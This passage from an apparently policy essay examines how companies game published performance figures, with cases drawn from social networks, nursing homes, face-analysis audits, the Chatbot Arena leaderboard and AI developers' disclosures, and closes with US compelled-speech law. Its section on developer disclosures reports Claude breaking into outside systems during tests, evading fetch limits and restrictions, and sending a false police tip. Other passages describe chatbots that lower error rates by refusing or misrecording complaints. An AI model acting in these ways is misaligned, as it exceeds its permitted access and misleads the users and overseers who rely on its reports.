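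In the second half of 2020, Facebook began putting a link to the legal form next to each post, and by the first half of 2021 everyone in Germany had it. Facebook's *NetzDG Transparency Report* (2021) gives 77,671 complaints for those six months, about 88 times as many as in the first report. Some of the increase arose because the old form let a user list several posts in one complaint, while the new link accepts only one. But the number of posts reported also rose about 39-fold, from 1,704 to 67,028. Other things, such as wider knowledge of the law, may have contributed, but it is hard to believe that illegal content on Facebook in Germany increased that much in three years.

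The first clue was an implausibly large gap between the numbers that similar companies reported. If all three networks had hidden their complaint forms equally well, their numbers would have looked consistent and perhaps nobody would have asked about them. Friehe's staff repeatedly tested the networks' complaint systems on different phones and computers to gather proof. They found that the route to the form varied by device, and that networks often changed it and then changed it back within days or weeks. Formal hearings, with possible fines of up to €50 million, persuaded some networks to improve their forms and reports.

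The number of complaints a company receives is weak evidence of how it handles them. Bundesregierung (2020), the German government's evaluation of the law, describes a better test, conducted before the law took effect. In 2016 and early 2017, a youth-protection organization reported illegal posts to the networks through ordinary user accounts. YouTube removed 90 percent of them, Facebook 39 percent and Twitter 1 percent. When the organization reported the same posts under its own name, the networks removed nearly all of them. The test measured how the networks responded to ordinary users, and a company could not improve its result by hiding its complaint form.

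An AI company has even more control over complaints, because people may make them to its chatbot. Suppose a customer tells the electricity supplier's chatbot, "You said I had until Friday, and you've cut me off." The chatbot could file an incident report, or it could apologize, arrange a reconnection and record the conversation as a billing query. The second response might satisfy the customer, but the incident would be missing from the published count. A law could reduce the problem by defining complaints according to what customers say instead of which form they use. Outside testers could then submit test complaints and check how many the company counted.

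### Nurses and falls that the records got wrong

The simplest way to improve a figure is to report it falsely, and nursing homes again provide some of the best evidence. Since 2008 CMS has rated each American nursing home from one to five stars, based on inspections, staffing and measures of residents' health. Government inspectors carry out the inspections, but for years the homes reported the other figures themselves.

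Until 2018, nursing homes reported their staffing for only the two weeks before an inspection. CMS then switched to daily payroll records. In a July 2018 article for Kaiser Health News and The New York Times, Jordan Rau found that about seven in ten homes had lower staffing under the new method, with an average decrease of 12 percent.

Some of that gap had causes other than lying. Homes could often guess when inspectors would come and bring in extra nurses for those weeks, and the payroll method excludes some hours that people work, such as unpaid overtime. But the old figures had misled families whatever the reason. The daily records also showed how few staff many homes had on weekends, which a two-week total could not show. CMS cut the staffing rating of almost 1,400 homes to one star because they had gone too many days without a registered nurse or had not supplied usable payroll data.

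Nursing homes continued to report their residents' falls themselves. In September 2025 the inspector general compared those reports with hospitals' Medicare bills. The homes had failed to report 43 percent of the falls that caused a major injury and put a resident in the hospital. Homes with the lowest published fall rates were the least likely to report such falls, so families who relied on those rates may have chosen homes that underreported falls.

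CMS could instead count serious falls from hospital bills, though it would miss falls that didn't lead to a hospital visit. Payroll records and hospital bills are harder to fake than a form for a ratings website because they also determine whether a nurse gets paid and whether a hospital gets paid for treating a broken hip.

No such record exists for the crisis referrals that companion chatbots must report. Crisis lines could create one by asking callers where they got the number. Most people who see a referral never call, so calls would not match referrals, but large differences between apps would still be informative. If two apps each reported 18,000 referrals, and 900 callers mentioned the first app while 15 mentioned the second, California's Office of Suicide Prevention would have reason to look into the second.

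## How AI companies respond when their performance is published

Most of the new chatbot laws have not yet produced any figures, so the direct evidence on how AI companies respond to publication comes from outsiders' tests, public rankings, and numbers that developers chose to release. This evidence includes one large, fast improvement and some of the same gaming seen among airlines and nursing homes.

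### Face analysis before and after an audit

Gender Shades, a study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested software that guesses from a photograph whether someone is male or female. In May 2017, they tried products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii (Face++) on photographs of members of parliament, roughly half of whom had darker skin. All three products made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on men.

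The companies received the results privately in December 2017, and The New York Times reported them in February 2018. Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies, Kairos and Amazon. In the table, the gap is a product's highest error rate for any group minus its lowest.

| | Errors, 2017 | Errors, 2018 | Gap, 2017 | Gap, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
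| Microsoft | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Face++ | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| IBM | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Kairos | not tested | 6.6% | not tested | 22.5 points |
| Amazon | not tested | 8.7% | not tested | 31.4 points |

IBM released a new version 66 days after it received the private results, and Microsoft and Face++ took about six months. IBM's update came two weeks after the newspaper story, so the company had probably started work before any customer could react. But IBM knew that the results would be published, so it is unclear how much of its response came from learning the results and how much from fear of publication.

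The comparison with Kairos and Amazon is weaker than it looks because nobody had tested either company in 2017. They may have been improving just as fast from a worse start. Raji and Buolamwini acknowledge that they can't draw conclusions about the two companies' rate of improvement.

Still, the audit very probably caused much of the change. IBM and Microsoft both mentioned it when they released their updates. The largest improvement was for darker-skinned women, the group the audit had highlighted, although a general advance in the technology would also have helped most where errors were most common. The companies did not have the test photographs during this period, so they could not train their software on them, but they could have collected similar ones from the published description.

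IBM also published its own result, an error rate of 3.46 percent for darker-skinned women on its reconstruction of the test. Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97 percent. IBM's rate was about a fifth of theirs because it counted only the answers in which its software was more than 99 percent confident.

Amazon improved after Raji and Buolamwini named it. *Saving Face* (2020) tested how well several companies' systems guessed gender from photographs of celebrities and found a gap of only 0.5 points for Amazon and 0.25 for Microsoft, compared with 19.1 for Clarifai. But large gaps remained on other tasks, even at the companies that had nearly eliminated the gap in guessing gender. The multitask model predicts this pattern when outsiders publish results for only one task.

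An accurate product can also do harm, for instance if police use it to follow protesters. In June 2020, after nationwide protests over race and policing, IBM left the facial recognition market, and Amazon and Microsoft paused sales to police. The protests seem a more likely cause of these decisions than any error rate.

### A ranking of openness

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports the third round of a project that scores AI developers from 0 to 100 on how much they disclose. The average score was 37 in October 2023, 58 in May 2024 and just under 41 in December 2025. Based on those averages alone, companies disclosed more after the first ranking, then reversed most of that increase.

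But the method changed each time. In 2023 the researchers looked for public information on ten companies. In 2024 they kept the same 100 questions but asked companies to submit reports, which could include previously unpublished information. Companies disclosed something new on an average of 16.6 questions each, which explains much of the rise. For 2025 the researchers rewrote many of the questions, scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time, and had to gather the information themselves for six of the 13 companies.

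Comparing only companies that appeared in both of the last two rounds removes the effect of newcomers. Amazon, Anthropic and Google lost between 2 and 6 points, OpenAI lost 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. Harder questions could account for the small losses, but probably not for all of Meta's or Mistral's. The developer AI21 Labs also stopped disclosing some information between rounds. It reported the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

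IBM scored 95 out of 100 on the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, the highest score in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI finished in the middle. Unraveling theory predicts more disclosure than this, because buyers should assume that a company that stays silent has something to hide. The index's report suggests that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but gain little from a high one. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored much higher than the rest, perhaps because a corporate buyer can demand answers before signing a contract.

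The subjects companies disclose least about include how people use their models after release and what effects that use has. Mandatory statistics would cover both. The researchers don't expect market pressure to improve disclosure on many of the weakest subjects, which supports the case for a mandate. But the index measures openness, so a company with a bad chatbot could still earn 95 points by describing it thoroughly.

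### Picking the best of 27 submissions

Developers compete much harder over rankings of how good their models are. In Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard run by LMArena, a visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site uses millions of these votes to score each model.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some developers privately tested many versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and published the score of only one. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4 in April 2025, and Google tested 10 in the first three months of that year.

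Private testing helps developers partly because luck affects a score based on a limited number of votes. Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice without telling LMArena. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the margins of error overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is true, but a developer who can enter many versions and keep the one with the highest score can benefit from that noise. If a developer enters 27 identical copies, each with a margin of error of 20 points either way, the best copy will on average score about 20 points above the model's true score.

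LMArena calculates a smaller advantage, about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and argues that it fades as new visitors vote on the released model. New votes correct for luck but not for tuning, where a developer picks or trains the version that best suits the voters' taste. Singh and colleagues trained a small model on different mixtures of data. When 70 percent of the data came from the Arena, the model won 49.9 percent of comparisons on a test that resembles the leaderboard, up from 23.5 percent with none. It gained little on other tasks. LMArena replies that this test has only 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so it can't replace human votes.

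Meta's Maverick model reached second place on the leaderboard in April 2025, but people who tried it were puzzled because it seemed worse than models ranked below it. The version on the leaderboard was "optimized for conversationality" and differed from the one the public could use, according to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*.

Several of the study's authors worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and LMArena's standing depends on people trusting its scores. LMArena says that its testing policy had been public since March 2024, that any developer could use it, and that Cohere itself had tested nine unreleased models in 2025. It had also said in its defense that it publishes only the score of the model a company releases. The blogger Simon Willison found that answer disappointing because it doesn't address the scores that companies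 discard without publishing them.

Singh and colleagues want LMArena to publish every submitted score and limit developers to perhaps three private versions at a time. LMArena agreed only to mark a score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes arrive, and only if the developer had tested more than ten versions at once.

An electricity supplier could try ten versions of its chatbot on small groups of customers and report only the error rate of the best one. To prevent this, a mandate would have to cover every conversation in the quarter, including those with versions the supplier later dropped.

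### What developers publish about real use

Some developers already publish figures on deployed behavior, though no law requires it. The most detailed are probably those OpenAI released in October 2025 on sensitive conversations. Besides the suicide figures already described, OpenAI estimated that 0.07 percent of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15 percent showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot.

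These percentages have clear denominators, but they describe the users. OpenAI reported the chatbot's own conduct only as relative changes. It estimated that after an update, responses that fell short of its standards became about 80 percent rarer in conversations about emotional reliance, and 65 percent rarer in those about suicide and those about psychosis and similar conditions. A 65 percent fall could mean from 20 percent to 7 percent, or from 1 percent to 0.35 percent, and the difference would matter to a parent deciding whether to let a child use the chatbot.

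OpenAI did give actual rates for its tests, which use deliberately difficult conversations. On psychosis and similar conditions, the share of inadequate responses in the tests fell from 73 percent to 8 percent. That is a relative drop of 89 percent, compared with a 65 percent drop in real use. Responses on emotional reliance also improved more in the tests than in real use, while the improvements on suicide were close. Hard cases may improve at a different pace from ordinary ones, but the same pattern would also appear if engineers had optimized for the tests, so a regulator should prefer figures from real conversations.

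Companies that publish figures voluntarily also choose when to do so. OpenAI announced these numbers along with an improvement, and it had not been required to publish the worse rates a quarter earlier. It added emotional reliance and other mental health emergencies to its standard tests for future models, but gave no date for its next estimates from real use.

Anthropic publishes some figures, including account bans and appeals, every six months. Its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports that the company banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026 and reversed 42,000 of the bans after 398,000 appeals. For the same months of 2025, *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) gives 690,000 bans, 35,000 appeals and about 1,000 reversals. For the six months before that, Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) gives 1.1 million bans, 36,000 appeals and 1,500 reversals.

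The number of bans rose more than 16-fold in a year. Without the total number of accounts, outsiders can't tell how much of that increase came from growth, more abuse or stricter enforcement. The definition of a ban may also have widened. The 2025 page ties bans to breaches of the usage policy, while the 2026 page also mentions the general terms of service and the rules on which countries may use the product. The share of appeals that succeeded rose from about 3 to 11 percent, which is as hard to interpret as the share of an insurer's denials that are overturned. Because bans are actions the company takes against users, these figures provide almost no information about the quality of Claude's answers.

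Anthropic has also begun to publish accounts of its models' misbehavior. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. In each, Claude was told that it was in a simulation, but a misconfigured security test had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. It later found the fourth in a set of transcripts with internet access that the scan had missed. It then searched 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

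Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is about 2 per 100,000, while four in 481 million is less than 0.001 per 100,000. The wider search was more thorough, but it included huge numbers of transcripts from work unrelated to hacking, where a break-in was unlikely. A company that wanted to report a low incident rate could use that larger denominator without lying. Neither rate describes public use, because all four incidents happened in tests.

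In October, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which covers less serious behavior on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, worked around restrictions on data, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on what it could fetch. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that one model sent a police department a false tip about a homicide. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal, restricted some kinds of internet access during testing, and briefed the White House. According to IANS, the disclosure prompted a White House directive telling AI companies to secure their systems.

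The restrictions probably resulted more from Anthropic discovering the problem than from the problem becoming public. If IANS is right, the directive is a clearer effect of disclosure, and it also reached other companies.

Anthropic's researchers have published at least one unflattering statistic about Claude. The Biggish's *Anthropic finds AI assistants distort reality in 1-in-1,300 conversations, rates climbing* summarizes their analysis of 1.5 million Claude conversations. About one in 1,300 involved what they called reality distortion, such as Claude giving false information that the user believed. Such harmful patterns became more common between late 2024 and late 2025.

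| | Denominator | Regular schedule | Comparable with other companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI on users in distress | Weekly users, or messages | No | No, because it uses its own definitions |
| OpenAI on inadequate responses | Gives only the percentage change in real use | Tests repeat with new models | No |
| Anthropic on banned accounts | None | Every six months | No, because ban policies differ |
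| Anthropic on break-ins during tests | Transcripts searched | No | No, because the tests differ |
| Anthropic on unintended actions | None, since it describes examples | More frequent reports planned | No |
| Anthropic on reality distortion | Conversations | No | No |

The last column is where a mandate would help most, because no company can set common definitions by itself.

### Two ways to move each figure

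A deployer would have many ways to change the four proposed figures. The electricity supplier could lower its chatbot's error rate honestly by renting a better model, or by rewriting the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation, so that the chatbot looks up a tariff before answering. It could also game the figure by blocking questions about disputed bills, or by telling the chatbot to keep its answers general, since a statement like "Prices depend on your tariff" is never wrong.

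A falling refusal rate is an improvement if the supplier's chatbot has learned to distinguish questions about a tripped fuse from questions about dangerous wiring work. But the supplier could also lower the rate by loosening the filter that stops the chatbot from revealing other customers' account details. Or it could have the chatbot list web pages instead of addressing the question, and that reply may be counted as an answer.

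The escalation rate falls when the chatbot solves more problems, but also when the supplier hides the button for reaching a person or makes customers ask three times. If only completed transfers count, the rate also falls when the supplier cuts staff and customers give up in the queue. A more useful figure would be the share of customers who asked for a person and reached one. Customers who can't find the button will still type that they want a human, so the supplier would find it harder to leave them out of the count.

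The supplier could prevent incidents by limiting what its chatbot can do, for example by having an employee approve every change to a payment plan. Anthropic's limits on internet access during tests are a similar fix. But a company can also report fewer incidents by searching for them less. If Anthropic had stopped after its first scan, it would have reported three break-ins instead of four. A supplier could also lower its incident rate by counting every opened chat window as a conversation, even if the customer typed nothing.

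### Refusing half the hard questions

Suppose a chatbot receives 1,000,000 requests in a quarter. It gets 1 percent of the 900,000 easy ones wrong (9,000) and 10 percent of the 100,000 hard ones (10,000), for an error rate of 1.9 percent. The deployer then has it refuse half of the hard requests, chosen at random, as surgeons did when they turned away dangerous cases. The chatbot now answers 950,000 requests and gets 14,000 wrong, so its error rate falls to about 1.5 percent even though none of its answers have improved.

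The table compares this with two other changes that also remove 5,000 errors. In one, the chatbot refuses only the 10,000 requests it is least sure about, half of which it would have got wrong. In the other, it gives vague but true replies to a random half of the hard requests.

| | Wrong answers | Error rate | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 19,000 | 1.9% | 0% |
| Refuses half of the hard requests | 14,000 | 1.5% | 5% |
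| Refuses the 10,000 riskiest requests | 14,000 | 1.4% | 1% |
| Gives vague replies to half of the hard requests | 14,000 | 1.4% | 0% |

A reader who sees only the overall error rate would mistake the first change for an improvement. The refusal rate would show that the chatbot was turning more people away. Separate error rates for easy and hard requests, which case-mix adjustment requires anyway, would also show that the chatbot had become no better at either, but not how many people it had turned away.

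Whether refusing is bad for customers depends on the stakes. Of the 50,000 people refused at random, 45,000 would have received a right answer and 5,000 a wrong one. If a refusal leaves people as well off as before they asked, refusing at random helps on balance only if a wrong answer does more than nine times as much harm as a right answer does good. A wrong answer about opening hours is clearly not that harmful, but a wrong answer about the dose of a dangerous drug may well be. Refusing only the riskiest requests is much better, because it prevents the same 5,000 errors while withholding only 5,000 right answers. Readers can see that difference from the two published rates together.

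Error and refusal rates don't detect vague replies, which have the best-looking figures in the table. Fifty thousand customers got nothing useful, yet the error rate fell and the refusal rate stayed at zero. Only a separate count of partial answers would show this.

### Changes that take days

AI deployers can respond faster than hospitals, which need years to train better surgeons, or IBM, which needed about two months to improve its face software. A deployer can rewrite a system prompt or add a filter in an afternoon, and the change reaches every customer at once. Developers can also change the models quickly. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reports that in early September 2025, OpenAI was starting to send conversations with signs of acute distress to models that follow safety rules more consistently. The company planned to launch as many further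 protections as it could that year.

A supplier that learns in April that its chatbot misstates a tariff could fix the problem long before the July figures, which would make quarterly publication far more useful than a hospital report based on three-year-old operations. But the supplier could game the figures just as quickly. If it knew that reviewers would sample its conversations only in the last of a quarter's 13 weeks, it could switch on a strict filter for that week, cutting errors from 2 percent to 1 percent, and switch it off afterward. The published rate would be 1 percent, but the true rate for the quarter would be about 1.9 percent. Sampling from every week would remove most of the benefit of gaming, because the supplier would have to keep the filter on all quarter, refusing customers throughout, to get the lower figure.

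## Checking the figures, and the legal limits on requiring them

A published error rate is of little use if nobody outside the company can check it. Payroll records showed that nursing homes had inflated their staffing figures, and Cruise paid penalties for a crash report that its own video contradicted. An auditor of AI statistics would mostly have to rely on conversation logs, which the company controls and which contain customers' private information. California's legislators removed a requirement for independent audits from SB 243 before passing it. In the United States, companies can also argue that the Constitution protects them from having to publish some figures.

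### Re-labeling a sample

The most direct check is for an outside auditor to draw random conversations from the log and judge them afresh. The 95 percent margin of error is roughly:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Here p is the error rate and n is the number of conversations. If the auditor reads 1,000 conversations and finds errors in 2 percent, the margin is about 0.9 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 1.1 and 2.9 percent.

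That would expose a company that claimed 0.5 percent, but it wouldn't reliably rank two similar companies. If one company's true rate is 2 percent and another's is 3 percent, the auditor needs about 3,800 conversations from each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. For rates of 2 and 2.5 percent, the auditor needs about 13,800 from each.

Checking whether a company labeled its own sample honestly takes less work. The electricity supplier's reviewers checked 2,000 tariff answers and marked 60 wrong. A supplier that wants a low figure will have labeled some wrong answers as correct, so the auditor should concentrate on the other 1,940. If it re-labels 300 of them and finds no errors, the rule of three implies that at most about 1 percent of the 1,940 are wrong, and the sample's true error rate is at most about 4 percent. If it finds 9 errors, there are probably about 58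 among the 1,940, and the sample's error rate is nearly 6 percent instead of 3. The auditor's staff shouldn't know how the supplier labeled each answer. Some disagreement is innocent, especially on subjects where even psychiatrists disagree.

These checks don't help if the worst conversations are missing from the log. The supplier rents its model from a developer that presumably bills by use, so the auditor can compare the log with the bill. If the developer charged for 600,000 requests and the log contains 540,000, a tenth are missing. If 10 percent of the missing answers were wrong, a reported error rate of 3 percent should have been 3.7 percent.

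### Test accounts and outside records

Auditors can also pose as customers and ask questions they already know the answers to, then look for their conversations in the log and see how the company labeled them. If the chatbot gave testers 40 wrong answers and the company's reviewers marked 25 of them as correct, the published error rate is too low.

But testers' questions aren't a random sample of customers' questions, so the share the chatbot gets wrong in tests doesn't measure its error rate with customers. A company might also recognize test accounts and treat them better. An electricity supplier, for example, could easily spot an account with no meter, so a regulator would do better to recruit real customers. Companies' terms of service may forbid such testing, which is one reason *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommends legal protection for outside evaluators. It also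 recommends protecting whistleblowers, who may know, for example, that a manager told reviewers to be lenient.

Court cases and complaints to regulators, for instance about wrongful disconnections, are a slower way to check the figures. Court records are incomplete, though. Wei and Heim (2026) note in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* that manufacturers have used confidential settlements and protective orders to keep product defects from the public.

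### Reports from the public

An audit finds only the kinds of error that the auditor looks for. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) proposes collecting reports directly from people who think a particular AI system has harmed them. The company, a business customer such as a hospital, or an outsider such as a government agency could run the scheme, looking for patterns in the reports and acting on them. A company can fix its system immediately but may ignore the results. Outsiders can use publicity or the law, though they can't change the system themselves.

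Dai and colleagues' main model is the American system for reporting side effects of vaccines. One report of a heart problem after a vaccination proves little, but investigators worry if such reports are more frequent than expected by chance. Analysis of these reports helped establish that the raised risk of heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination was mostly in younger men. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau instead forwards each complaint about a bank to the bank, which must reply. Dai and colleagues knew of no enforcement or legislation that had come from analyzing the whole complaint database, although academics had found worrying trends in it.

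Informal reports have already changed a chatbot's behavior. In April 2025, users complained on social media that an update had made ChatGPT flatter them and endorse dangerous ideas, and OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. OpenAI did not respond as quickly to accounts of people developing delusions during long conversations with ChatGPT, many of them posted on Reddit. That problem was harder to fix, but Dai and colleagues suspect the response was also slower because Reddit made the cases look like individual stories.

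Public reports, like other complaints, can't verify an error rate, but they can help an auditor decide where to look. If customers with prepayment meters make up a tenth of the supplier's customers but send half the reports, either they complain more readily or the chatbot serves them badly. Re-labeling a few hundred of their conversations would help determine which.

### Who would read the conversations

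Re-labeling 1,000 of the supplier's 400,000 conversations means a stranger reads one in 400. Most of those will be about bills, but a companion app's sample would include confessions, sexual fantasies and suicidal thoughts.

The public needs to see only the rates, and the regulator usually needs only the counts behind them. The auditor could read conversations on the company's own computers, without being able to copy them, after software had removed names and account numbers. Removing too much would make some answers impossible to check. For example, the auditor can't tell whether an answer about a tariff is right without knowing the customer's tariff, so the software could replace the account number with a code and keep the tariff. Very small counts also need care, because reporting one crisis referral in a small town might identify someone.

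Asking users for permission would bias the sample, although it seems fairer. If a fifth of users refused, and the chatbot made errors in 4 percent of their conversations and 2 percent of everyone else's, the audit would find an error rate of 2 percent when the true rate was 2.4 percent.

Software can reduce how much people have to read. Anthropic's Clio sorts Claude conversations into clusters and has Claude label each cluster, so an analyst can learn what people use the model for without reading every chat. But a label like "questions about medication" doesn't show whether the answers were right. An independent reviewer still has to read some of the conversations, if only to check the software.

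### Publication or candor

The Aviation Safety Reporting System encourages candor by keeping reports confidential. It also helps that, with some exceptions, the Federal Aviation Administration can't use the reports to punish anyone, and that NASA, which runs the system, doesn't regulate airlines. NASA has received more than 2 million reports since 1975.

The model doesn't transfer easily. American railroads got a similar program, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined, and some of them later quit because they thought it was ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that AI companies would be more willing, since they compete fiercely and already keep a lot secret.

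Penalties may also help. Wei and Heim cite Kesari's finding that laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced identity-theft complaints by about 10 percent. Some states had exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there used the exemption even when the thief had also taken the key. Complaints fell by 13 percent in states that closed this loophole.

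Confidentiality matters much more for incident reports than for error rates. An auditor can count a chatbot's wrong answers from the log without anyone having to confess. But a pilot who reports a near-collision may be admitting a mistake that nobody else might ever discover. An engineer who noticed in March that a chatbot was giving out wrong disconnection dates after an update, and told nobody until May, is in a similar position.

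Wei and Heim say that few systems try both to learn from mistakes and to punish them, because the two aims require opposite designs. They suggest a separate system for each. CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, proposes a hybrid system for AI. Companies would have to report certain incidents, usually to a government agency. Professionals could report others voluntarily, the public could also submit reports, and an independent agency would investigate the most serious incidents. CSET bases this partly on health care, where voluntary reporting missed incidents and produced data that weren't comparable.

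Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) describes a similar plan from The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit. The plan would require companies to report deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and threats involving weapons of mass destruction, while reporting near misses and operational failures would be voluntary. Both plans could supplement regular public rates. The supplier would then publish its error rate every quarter, report a customer's death to a regulator within days, and let its engineers describe near misses in confidence to an agency with no power to fine it.

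### What companies object to

A small company has to check nearly as many conversations as a large one to get the same margin of error. To match the 0.9-point margin that the supplier gets from 1,000 conversations, a deployer with only 3,000 conversations would have to check about 750. At five minutes each, that is more than 60 hours of work every quarter, which is trivial for a large company but not for a firm of four people. The usual answer is to exempt smaller companies, as California's 2022 law on social media reports did for those with less than $100 million in annual revenue. Small deployers could also report once a year or accept a wider margin.

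Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Bloomberg Government that incident reports could lead to litigation. Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society replied that a company that took part, learned from incidents and made improvements would have evidence that it had acted reasonably. That argument would not help a supplier that published the same 3 percent error rate for two years and did nothing, and its customers' lawyers could use the figures against it. That may be a good thing, but it gives companies a reason to keep fewer records, which Wei and Heim report some firms already do. A law could keep confidential near-miss reports out of court while leaving the conversation logs available to injured customers.

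Publishing an error rate poses little risk to trade secrets because it reveals almost nothing about how a system works. The number of users or conversations is more sensitive because rivals could use it to track a company's growth, but many of the other figures are meaningless without it. Reporting that number as a range is a reasonable compromise. AB 2013, a California law on training data, lets AI developers give the approximate size of their datasets in ranges. Elon Musk's xAI objected that the law would still expose trade secrets. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law and, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026), criticized the company for relying on "generalizations and hypotheticals".

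Thierer also warned that broad mandates can fail to produce useful information, and wanted reporting limited to critical incidents involving specific capabilities. Europe's abandoned stock-execution reports support the warning. But critical incidents are too rare to show anything about the ordinary errors most customers meet, and requiring a few well-defined rates would address his objection better than requiring none. Sean McGregor, who started the AI Incident Database, argued that careful companies need good statistics too, because without them the public blames the whole industry for the harm its worst company does.

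### How American courts test compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it, and a law that makes a company publish a statistic compels speech. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes three tests that a court might apply.

| Test | Where it applies | What the government must show |
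|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Most laws that dictate what someone says | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest |
| *Central Hudson* | Commercial speech | The law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary |
| *Zauderer* | Commercial disclosures that are "purely factual and uncontroversial" | The duty is reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome |

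The choice of test often decides the case, because laws rarely survive strict scrutiny and most disclosure laws survive the lenient *Zauderer* test. The latter comes from a 1985 Supreme Court case about an Ohio lawyer who advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, but didn't mention that they might owe court costs. The Court held that the state could require him to disclose that they might. Some judges now think the lenient test should apply only where a disclosure corrects something misleading. Others have applied it to cigarette warnings and to labels showing which country meat came from.

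The requirement that a disclosure be "uncontroversial" has also become harder to meet. In 2018 the Supreme Court refused to apply *Zauderer* to notices that California required in crisis pregnancy centers, because the notices concerned abortion. Courts have since struck down cancer warnings about the weedkiller glyphosate and about acrylamide, a chemical found in some cooked foods, because scientists disagreed about the risk.

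### X Corp. v. Bonta

The ruling that most threatens AI statistics concerns California's social media law, AB 587. The law required large platforms to report to the state twice a year on whether and how they defined hate speech or racism, extremism, disinformation, harassment, foreign political interference and, after an amendment, drug distribution. For each category, they also had to report how many posts they had flagged, how many they had acted on, how many people had seen those posts, and how often users had won appeals. X, formerly Twitter, sued, but the trial judge applied *Zauderer* and let the law stand.

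In September 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reversed that decision. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, Judge Smith (2024) wrote that the reports were not commercial speech, because they would make a company reveal its opinions on "intensely debated and politically fraught topics". California called the law a mere transparency measure, but he answered that the issue was what it made transparent. Customers might want to know the political affiliations of a platform's managers, he reasoned, but their interest wouldn't turn a law requiring that disclosure into a regulation of commerce. The court then applied strict scrutiny, which California didn't claim the law could pass.

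The court blocked the statistics requirement along with the definitions because the law sorted the statistics by the same categories. But Smith distinguished a Texas law that required "high-level statistics" on moderation without mentioning controversial topics, and he left open whether California could require platforms to describe how they enforce their rules in general. In February 2025 California settled the case and agreed not to enforce the blocked provisions.

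A court can block even a requirement to publish a simple count. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), a judge in the US District Court for the Northern District of California blocked a rule that social media companies publish each year how many minors used their services. He saw no reason why publishing the number would reduce children's use of social media.

### The later rulings

A New York judge has since reached the opposite result on a law much like AB 587. The Stop Hiding Hate Act makes social media companies disclose how they deal with hate speech, extremism and disinformation, and X sued over that law too. Judge John Cronan dismissed the case in August 2026. He held that the law only requires companies "to speak truthfully about their offerings", according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk’s X Suit Against New York Law on Hate-Speech, Disinformation* (2026). A trial judge's decision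 doesn't bind other courts, so companies in California can still rely on the Ninth Circuit's ruling.

In June, New York's highest court had made another law easier to defend. Bloomberg Law's *New York Online Hate Speech Law Clears First Amendment Hurdle* (2026) reports that the court read the state's law on "hateful conduct" online as not requiring companies to adopt the state's definition of the term. A federal appeals court must consider that reading in a lawsuit over the law.

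The case closest to AI statistics is xAI's challenge to AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal ruled that these summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people choose between AI models. But he applied the *Central Hudson* test instead of *Zauderer*, which is easier for the government to meet, and said it was too early to decide whether the law demanded more than necessary. Sokhansanj and Arnold note that he also saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win.

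xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. In July 2026 California's attorney general argued there that the law regulates "classic commercial speech", as MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) reports, and the Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes a brief it filed on the state's side a week later. The appeal could determine which test applies to most AI disclosure laws in the western states, where many of the largest developers are based.

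### Which figures are likely to survive

Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts instead of judgments, to tie those facts to a product, and not to make companies adopt the government's view of a disputed subject. Some of the proposed figures would fit this advice better than others.

| Figure | Legal position | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Share of customers who asked for a human and reached one | Safer | A fact about a service |
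| Errors on tariffs, checked against the price list | Safer | The company's own terms settle what is wrong |
| Number of crisis referrals | Fairly safe | A simple count, though on a sensitive subject |
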